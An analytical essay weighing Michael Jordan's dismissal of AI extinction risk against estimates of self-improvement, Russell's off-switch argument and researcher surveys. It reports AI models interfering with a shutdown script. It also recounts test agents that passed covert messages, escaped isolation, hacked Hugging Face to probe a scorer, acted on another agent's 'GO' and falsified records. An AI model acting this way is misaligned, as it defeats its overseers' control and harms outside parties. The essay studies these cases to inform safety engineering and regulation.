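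Jordan has worked on the technique himself. In 2015 he, Philipp Moritz, Robert Nishihara and Ion Stoica published SparkNet, a system for training neural networks on a cluster of ordinary machines. Each machine trains its own copy of the network on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps. The system then averages the weights and sends the result back to all the machines. It is hard to see how he could call this step incredible, unless he was thinking of copies of a brain.

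Hinton's picture describes training very well but everyday use much less well. Even in training, the copies have to average their weights often, because networks that train apart for a long time drift until averaging their weights no longer works. In ordinary products the weights stay fixed after training, so a million copies of a chatbot talking to a million people don't learn from one another. They can exchange notes, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did, but that is closer to talking than to sharing weights.

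Even copies that never learn anything new could matter because of their number. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI systems reached expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's Pachocki.

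### Whether the growth would feed itself

Even savings at 5% interest grow exponentially. The worry is about growth whose percentage rate itself keeps rising, which I. J. Good, a statistician like Jordan, called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that Good's optimism about such a machine depended on people being able to keep it under control.

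An explosion doesn't follow automatically, because ideas get harder to find. Economists describe the balance with a number, r, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, greater efficiency lets the same computers run more AI researchers.

Suppose the first doubling of total effort takes 12 months. With r = 1, every later doubling also takes 12 months, which is exponential growth. With r = 0.5, the next two take about 17 and 24 months, and progress keeps slowing. With r = 1.5, they take about 8.5 and 6 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

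Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues say the estimates rely on limited data and simplified models.

Several things could delay the work. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and if experiments must grow along with the largest models, the available data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Training runs can take three months or more. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, although models can learn mathematics and programming from their own attempts. Some research tasks may also stay hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which ones.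 Jordan, who has argued for years that real systems are harder than demonstrations, could have used any of these points against Hinton.

Full automation is also some way off. Chan and colleagues note that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI did 26% of the tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research and development would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do 50% of the tasks to double the speed and 90% to multiply it by ten. The calculation is crude, because an AI may also do useful work that nobody would have paid a person to do. But it explains how a company can hand over a lot of research before its progress speeds up much. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

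Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how strong the feedback is now. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own, without more staff or computing power, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Judging by engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

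The strength of the loop is 9/15, or 0.6. If new staff and computers bring one unit of progress, the better AI that results brings another 0.6, which brings another 0.36, and so on to a total of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 units. The loop multiplies what people put in, but it dies away if they stop adding to it. At 12% instead of 9%, the total would be 5 units, at 14% it would be 15, and at 15% it would have no limit.

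Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the 9% has been rising. The calculation also depends heavily on self-reports. Technical workers in a survey by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model put the figure at about four times. In a trial that METR published in 2025, however, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to doubt the surveys.

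The pace of progress won't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model to show that AI can advance quickly without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate.

Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that engineers use self-improving algorithms all the time without trouble. That is true, and better computer chips have long helped to design better chips. But whether this leads to an explosion depends on how strong the feedback is, and he offered no estimate. Published estimates, based on poor data, put it below the threshold for an explosion but rising. They justify a good deal of doubt about an explosion, but not his claim that the step lacks all credibility.

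### A goal that is slightly wrong

Stuart Russell, Jordan's colleague at Berkeley and the co-author of a standard textbook on AI, and Bostrom have argued for years that a capable machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing the goal, because either would make the goal harder to reach. This argument for concern doesn't depend on copying the brain or on an intelligence explosion. Russell's usual example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to protect itself even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

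Suppose a hospital gives a program the goal of making its waiting list of 1,000 patients as short as possible. The managers want people to get treatment sooner, but the goal mentions only the length of the list. The program finds that it can delete anyone who misses a phone call, which would cut the list to 100. A manager notices and decides to correct the goal. After that correction, the program could cut the list only to 700, by scheduling operations better.

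The program could instead block the correction, for example by locking the manager's account. If that fails, the manager shuts the program down and the list stays at 1,000. If the chance of failure is p, the expected length of the list after blocking is 100 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × p = 100 + 900p, which is less than 700 whenever p is below two-thirds.

A weak program with a 90% chance of failure would therefore accept the correction, since blocking it gives an expected list of 910. A stronger program with the same goal but a 10% chance of failure would block it, since its expected list is 190. The hospital therefore can't infer from the weak program's good behaviour what the strong one would do. For the same reason, people who make this argument are little reassured by the harmlessness of today's chatbots.

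Russell's remedy is a machine that is unsure what people want. He worked out a simple case with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, all then at Berkeley, in a 2016 paper, "The Off-Switch Game". Suppose the program gives equal odds to deleting those patients doing 20 units of good or 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it asks the manager, who will stop it only when the action is harmful, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. So it asks, and the manager's objection gives it useful information. But if it is certain of the 20 units, asking gains it nothing, and if the manager also sometimes makes mistakes, asking lowers the expected benefit.

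The remedy depends on the manager usually knowing best and on the truth being among the possibilities the program considers. Nobody has yet trained a large language model to work this way.

Jordan's point about hidden knowledge bears on this argument, because the program can't see everything the manager knows or plans, and that raises its chance of failure. But information asymmetry also works against the manager, who doesn't know what the program is doing behind the shortened list. Jordan's points about the brain don't bear on the argument, and neither do his doubts about pooled learning, which at most affect how soon a strong program arrives.

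His training in economics should make the first half of the argument familiar to him. An employer who pays workers according to a measure often gets a better measure without a better result, and some hospitals in the British health service have manipulated their waiting lists to meet targets. His best answer is probably an engineer's, which is to test the rule before using it and put the off switch where the program can't reach it. This depends on the engineers staying ahead of the program, which is harder if the program is much more capable.

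A sceptic can also deny that language models have fixed goals. They don't calculate the length of a list and minimise it, and their training leaves them with a mixture of habits. Some evidence suggests that one of these habits is to resist interruption. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that warns about AI risk, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and told it partway through that a script would shut down the computer. The model interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in only 7. The setting was artificial, but nobody had asked the model to resist, and the most likely explanation is that its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks.

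People could also lose control even if no machine resisted them. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and so give it more and more power. Jordan is better placed to answer this version of the argument, because his designs for markets try to keep people in the middle of the system.

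### Arguments about people

Much of what Jordan told Cerf was about the people who make the warnings. Jordan said many of the young staff came from the humanities, but Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Senioractu's *L'IA pourrait nous tuer, dit un lanceur d'alerte*. Coxon may still be naive about politics or business.

Jordan also said that Hinton had never created a company that offered "real services for real people". This is accurate, but only narrowly, because Hinton's research is in products that an enormous number of people use. In 2012 he founded DNNresearch with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. It had no products when Google bought it the following year, reportedly for $44 million. Google soon used the students' image-recognition method to let people search their own photographs,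 and Hinton worked there part-time for ten years.

People who have run a service know how long it takes to turn a working demonstration into something customers can depend on, which is relevant to how fast AI will spread. That experience has little to do with whether a program that is certain of a wrong goal would resist correction.

Bengio's case weakens the test further. In 2016 he helped to found Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI software and advice to businesses, and ServiceNow, an American software company, bought it four years later. Element AI was not a great commercial success, but it offered real services, and Bengio fears catastrophe as Hinton does. Jordan treats Bengio more gently, and told Cerf that he "is a little different" because he takes action and works directly on safety. But Bengio works on safety because he thinks the danger is real, and Jordan did not say where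 that reasoning goes wrong.

### "Not among researchers"

Cerf asked Jordan whether he saw real concern about the existential threat among young researchers every day. "Not among researchers," Jordan replied, and then described the companies' staff.

Many AI researchers do not dismiss the risk of extinction as Jordan does, according to the largest regular survey of the field. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that respondents gave an average chance of 18.3%, and a median of 10%, that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier. Across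 three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in total, 51% of the researchers gave a chance of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The question covers more than extinction, so 18% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone will die. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which they analysed 1,580. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

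Even if every researcher who did not answer would have given less than 10%, the 51% who gave at least that would still be about 760 people, or nearly 4% of everyone invited. All 760 had published at one of six leading venues. Jordan's statement therefore can't be literally true of the field, though the survey leaves open whether half of researchers hold this view or a small minority.

It is also a poor guide to the actual probability. The researchers gave 2042 as the date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when machines could automate every occupation. A gap of 56 years between answers to nearly the same question is a reason to treat all the numbers as rough expressions of unease. The date for the first question has at least moved earlier in every round, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. *Thousands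 of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers.

Chan and colleagues' paper is a different kind of evidence, since its authors put their names to an argument. They warn that an intelligence explosion could lead to a loss of control and, at the extreme, the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. They include Dawn Song, who works at Jordan's own university, and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts, where Jordan was a postdoctoral researcher. Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. Some of the other authors work for companies with an interest in the subject, but Barto and Song are academics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of the experts who signed the 2023 statement, which called for treating extinction by AI as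 a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, were also independent of the industry.

Other surveys show wide concern without measuring fear of extinction. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems, though they could want that for many reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how 272 experts judged 24 risks in late 2025. They thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. But a catastrophe here could mean a loss of $100 billion, which is far from extinction. With practical safeguards, five risks still exceeded 10%, and two of those, inequality with unemployment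 and the concentration of power, are close to what Jordan worries about.

The highest estimates do come from inside the laboratories, as he suggests. Klainerman cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. Irving's figure comes from interviews that Palisade Research recorded with current and former laboratory staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026) reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not a representative sample. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

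Jordan's answer is most defensible as a report of what he sees. He works in Paris among statisticians and economists, and the young researchers he meets there may seldom mention extinction. A person can also put the chance of extinction at 10% on a survey form and then not think about it for a year. But Jordan told Gomes in 2014 that he lived in a shell, so he should be cautious about describing the rest of the field.

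### What "science fiction" can mean

Jordan does not mean that superintelligence is impossible when he calls it science fiction. He told Cerf that it was not absurd, and he has given no argument that a machine could not outdo people in every field.

Jordan may mean that superintelligence is a long way off. In 2018 he thought human-imitative AI was very far away, which was a reasonable view then. That view is much harder to hold with confidence now that models have passed several of the limits he listed. AI that can do physical work, or that is better than people at everything, may still be far off.

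If he means that the question is badly posed, he has a fair point about the word "superintelligence", because people who use it seldom say what would count as one. But the waiting-list program raises the problem of control without any definition of superintelligence. The problem arises whenever the program has a wrong goal and a better than one-in-three chance of getting away with pursuing it.

Other sceptics say they can't rule out extinction by AI but mean that it is very improbable. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he could not rule out AI wiping out humanity, but thought it about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. Kaplan thinks AGI may already have arrived, so his doubts don't depend on the machines being weak. Jordan never puts a number on the risk in these interviews, and "not absurd" could mean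 one in a million or one in ten.

Jordan's evidence best justifies his dismissal if he means that the prediction lacks adequate support. That criticism fits the intelligence explosion fairly well, since the case for one relies on rough estimates of r, self-reported productivity and a feedback loop that still seems to be below the threshold. It fits Russell's argument less well, because its logic is simple and experiments have begun to produce small examples of the behaviour it predicts. Lack of support is a reason for uncertainty, which Jordan usually wants people to express as a range. A range wide enough to reflect the evidence on self-improvement would include outcomes he calls science fiction.

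## Safety as engineering: the 2026 incidents and the question of regulation

Jordan rejects the extinction scenarios, but he doesn't claim AI systems are safe. In May 2026 he told Machine Learning Street Talk that "AI safety" is a buzzword. He saw nothing wrong with building a system that nobody fully understands, as long as people then build the right things around it. On this view, safety depends on how models, people, rules and checks work together, so nobody can establish it by examining one model.

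Jordan's example is a bank whose neural network turns down a customer for a loan. She wants to know why, and a diagram of the network's inner workings wouldn't help her. Jordan would have another program find about 50 earlier applicants whom the network treats as similar to her, and show her which of them got a loan. If nearly all the successful ones had held the same job for two years and she has held hers for six months, she knows what to change. The list could still mislead her, since the network may have reacted to something that goes along with changing jobs, such as her postcode, so the bank would have to check its explanations as well as its decisions.

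He also pointed to airliners. He remembers many large crashes from his childhood, and he credits the improvement since then to autopilots working with pilots who step in when necessary. Better engines, radar and training helped too. So did government investigations, which he didn't mention. Investigators examine nearly every serious crash and publish what they find.

### Parts, failures and equations

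In his 2025 paper, Jordan argues that engineers brought chemical reactions and electromagnetism under control through modular, transparent design. An oil refinery, for instance, consists of pumps, furnaces and distillation columns, each with known limits. Engineers can design it piece by piece, and when something goes wrong they can find and repair the part that failed. An inspector can certify a pressure valve without understanding the rest of the refinery, so people outside the company can help regulate it.

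Engineers can't separate a language model into parts like this, for example by removing the part that handles medicine, testing it and putting it back. Jordan's demand for transparency is still compatible with his tolerance for systems nobody understands if engineers treat the model as one opaque part and make everything around it transparent, including what data it receives, what it may do without permission and who checks the results.

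He also says that AI lacks founding equations like Schrödinger's, on which he thinks chemical engineering rests. But in 1915, eleven years before Schrödinger published his equation, the American chemist Arthur D. Little described chemical plants as combinations of standard "unit operations", such as distilling and filtering. Chemical engineers got their standard parts from measurement and experience. AI engineers could likewise agree on standard parts, tested limits and accident reports without waiting for a theory, which makes Jordan's programme easier to begin.

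### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they needed. The main one was an experimental model that the company didn't intend to release. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave one another messages inside the company's systems, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data.

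The first such message dated from 12 May, during training. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They fixed what they could see and restarted the tests, and the agents soon began exchanging messages again. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its own agents the next day.

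OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit group that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many had tasks that the test's designers hadn't realised were impossible. OpenAI reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

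The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they had read a description of the test and inferred that the scorer would also check their method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

### His reading and the two reports

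Jordan told Cerf that the incident was partly fear marketing and partly something new in the models, but above all bad engineering. He said OpenAI had been running "rather stupid experiments, letting the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraging this behavior". He added that the "doomers" were then delighted to present the agents as self-aware and looking for a way to destroy humans.

OpenAI's account largely supports the charge of bad engineering. The company ran these tests without many of the protections it gives its customers. It also had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it didn't use them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Jerry Kaplan,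 the entrepreneur who thinks extinction by AI is about as likely as aliens landing, told Mounk that the words that came to mind were "incompetence and negligence". But he didn't blame OpenAI for switching off safety controls during a test, which he compared to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens.

But OpenAI did not let the agents do whatever they wanted. It tried to keep them offline and apart, and they got round both restrictions. Kaplan goes further than Jordan and calls it "completely false" that the agents broke out. Yet OpenAI had tested the enclosure beforehand, and the agents escaped by combining several flaws that nobody had known about. An engineer can still fairly blame OpenAI for using an enclosure that was clearly too weak to hold them.

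Jordan's word "encouraging" is accurate in a way he may not have intended. Nobody told the agents to attack another company. But during one training run behind the main model, agents searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools more and more often, and OpenAI says training reinforced this behaviour. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in July. It had encouraged the behaviour without noticing, which is the kind of failure that researchers who worry about misaligned AI have long expected.

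Jordan is right that some people told the story dramatically. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of "agent civilizations" rising and falling. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to Patel's phrases "giddy with excitement" and "sacrificed themselves", and would prefer the dry style of a crash report. Olson (2026) argues in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that such language distracts from the failures of the people at OpenAI. A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for the names of agents that had refused to take part, so that people could honour them.

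The investigators claimed much less than Jordan's "doomers". They described agents pursuing a test score, and Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last. That judgement is alarming, but it doesn't depend on the agents being self-aware or hostile.

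Both reports have limits. OpenAI was describing its own failure. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they had six days on the premises, relied heavily on AI programs to read the records, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company also chose the dates they could examine. Those dates left out most of the training in which the behaviour developed.

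### Bad engineering or an early sign

Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two camps, one that sees an outbreak of machine civilisation and one that sees an ordinary security failure. Most of the evidence fits a view between them. Poor engineering explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they kept going after some had written that the attack was outside their task. There would probably have been no break-in if OpenAI had run the same model in a stronger enclosure, and there would have been none if the model had reported that its task was impossible and stopped. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company judged the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

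The two failures combined in one exchange. An agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. An engineer would say that the system had no proper way to check who could authorise what. An alignment researcher would say that the agent should have known that another agent couldn't give it permission. Fixing either fault would have helped. A few agents refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

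The explanations differ more in what they imply about the future. If the trouble was mainly carelessness, careful companies should see fewer incidents as they learn. OpenAI found that its usual customer protections could cut the model's tendency to compromise systems more than a hundredfold, which supports Jordan's view. But the protections don't remove the problem, because companies run so many agents. If, for example, 10% of agents would try something dangerous without protections and 0.1% would with them, about 20 agents in a batch of 20,000 would still try.

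Other evidence suggests that the tendency can be stronger in more capable models. The Next Web reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had the problem too. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, which again fits both explanations.

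"Loss of control" describes what happened in July fairly well if it means that agents did serious things for days without their makers' knowledge. The loss was temporary, and OpenAI stopped the tests soon after its alarm. Extinction scenarios require a loss of control that people can't reverse, and nothing in July came near that. But people who fear such a loss have always said that smaller failures would come first, so bad engineering in 2026 is compatible with their view.

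### Where the chemical plant stops being a good model

Jordan compares AI with chemical engineering, where he says engineers never let explosions happen just to see the damage. But engineers have done roughly that. From the 1910s, the US Bureau of Mines set off coal-dust explosions in an experimental mine in Pennsylvania to learn how to prevent them. Testing a dangerous model is reasonable for the same reason. However, the Bureau used its own mine, while the OpenAI incident damaged someone else's property, and Jordan's comparison is strongest on that point.

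The comparison also holds for layers of protection. Suppose a tank overheats once in ten years, its alarm fails one time in ten and its relief valve fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, gas escapes about once in 10,000 years. OpenAI had several layers available but used too few.

The calculation assumes that the gas doesn't search for a way out, or learn from a leak in one valve how to get through the others. An agent can try one approach after another until it finds a case in which every layer fails. If each of 1,000 agents independently has only a 0.1% chance of finding a hole, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If that agent posts a message about it, the others can use it too.

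Unlike gas in a plant, AI agents can also tamper with the records of what they do. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications, in which an agent had disguised its actions, in about 7% of the records they evaluated. Engineers find out why a plant failed by reading its instruments, so to investigate AI failures the same way, they would need records that the agents can't access.

In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, but that a long task can create new risks as the agent gains new abilities. He wants each change to trigger a fresh decision on whether to continue the task. Chemical engineers also monitor a reaction as it runs, but they usually know in advance what it can turn into.

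Jordan's economics suits this problem better than his analogy with chemistry, because a mechanism designer would ask what an agent gains by breaking each rule. OpenAI's remedies include this idea. It now scores models in training on how they do a task as well as whether they finish it, and rewards them for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. An agent that can earn credit by reporting an impossible task has less reason to attack another company to try to complete it.

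### The charge of theatre

When Cerf asked about the calls to slow down, Jordan answered, "It's theater." He thinks the companies know they will keep going and want to look as if they are protecting humanity. At the same time, he said, "they would like to have total control over how they are regulated".

The companies took some steps that cost them money and time. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September Anthropic's Amodei published an essay urging the industry to pace its progress, and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped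 the run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools. Eight days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

A company that only wanted praise could have won it without shelving a flagship product. Yet other events fit Jordan's description. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after saying in a published account that the run was on hold. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, and two days later it began releasing the model with its strongest cyber abilities restricted. In February Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported. The companies do stop when something goes wrong,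 but so far they have decided for themselves when to start again.

The evidence on regulation is also mixed. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Jordan spoke to Cerf in late September, and the accord is a very good example of what he was complaining about. But on 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules. A company may sincerely want such rules and also hope to help write them.

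Jordan returned to regulation in November, at the end of his conversation with Schrepel, and discussed it through his work on data markets. The episode's reading list includes the European Union's data protection and AI laws and the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper "The Theory of Economic Regulation", which argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Jordan's suspicion of the AI companies is a version of that idea. Stigler's argument also applies to mature engineering. The US aviation regulator left much of the approval work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Aircraft designers had the equations and the modular parts, but the regulator didn't know enough about one of those parts.

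### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold a view close to Jordan's. They set out that view and a matching policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but remained tools. Like Jordan, they don't find it useful to treat AI as a humanlike intelligence, and they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect the large economic effects to take decades, because inventing a method is much quicker than building products with it and getting organisations to adopt them.

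Their policy has two main aims. One is to reduce uncertainty, for example by funding research on risks and tracking how AI systems fail. The other is resilience, or making society better able to withstand harm from any source. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so they would put more effort into filters that catch fraudulent emails when they arrive. They also want companies to limit what each AI system can access and to monitor what it does.

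They argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. A ban on releasing powerful models, for example, would leave a few companies in control of those models. According to a review on the law site Jotwell, they oppose only safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Their argument is compatible with laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or damage to the environment.

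The July break-in is a problem for one part of the argument in "AI as Normal Technology". The essay predicts that businesses will filter out misaligned systems, because a firm won't trust a program with anything important until it has proved reliable on lesser tasks. But OpenAI's model was a research system, and it did its damage before anybody could buy or reject it. Slow adoption doesn't protect outsiders from what happens inside a laboratory. However, OpenAI neglected the very precautions on access and monitoring that the essay recommends. The essay is being turned into a book, and the newsletter of the same name compares its view with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence.

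### What a regulator would have to do

Jordan's comparison with chemical plants suggests a programme for regulators, though he has not published one. Since 1992, American safety rules have required operators of plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to study what could go wrong and to begin investigating any accident or near miss within 48 hours. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to investigate what its team saw in late May, about six weeks before the break-in.

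Many people who fear extinction want similar things. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people and which stage of training produced the behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggested legally requiring companies to open their records after a severe incident, as airlines must after a crash.

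| Measure | Basis in Jordan's view | Support among people who fear extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | He lists auditors among the new roles through which regulators could step in | Strong, and Amodei and Altman have promised embedded evaluators |
| Outside investigation of incidents | He wants engineers to be able to trace a failure to its cause | Strong, and METR has asked for it |
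| Provenance records | He wants to know where data came from and how old they are | Strong for records of what agents do, weaker for the age of data |
| Liability and insurance | He expects insurers to have a role, and liability follows from the chemical comparison | Considerable, since Hinton and Bengio backed the California bill, which would have let the state sue |
| Limits on the pace of development | None, as he calls such appeals theatre | Strong, though people disagree about when to apply them |

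These measures get harder to apply if Jordan's forecast about open-weight models is right and companies run their own copies. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed. An auditor in San Francisco can't watch a model that a shipping firm runs in Rotterdam. Jordan's emphasis on the whole system would then put more of the duty on the shipping firm, which would need its own logs, access limits and somebody responsible for both. Insurers would struggle to set a price at first because they have few past accidents to base it on.

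Chemical regulators also have a power that Jordan doesn't discuss. Under the EU's Seveso rules, named after a 1976 accident at a chemical plant in Italy, they must close a site if its safety measures are seriously deficient. If an AI regulator with the same power had learned what OpenAI's team noticed in late May, it could have stopped the training runs and decided when they could resume, without needing the company's agreement. Such a pause would be narrower than the slowdown that Bengio wants, because it would apply to one company for a specific failure and end when the company fixed it.
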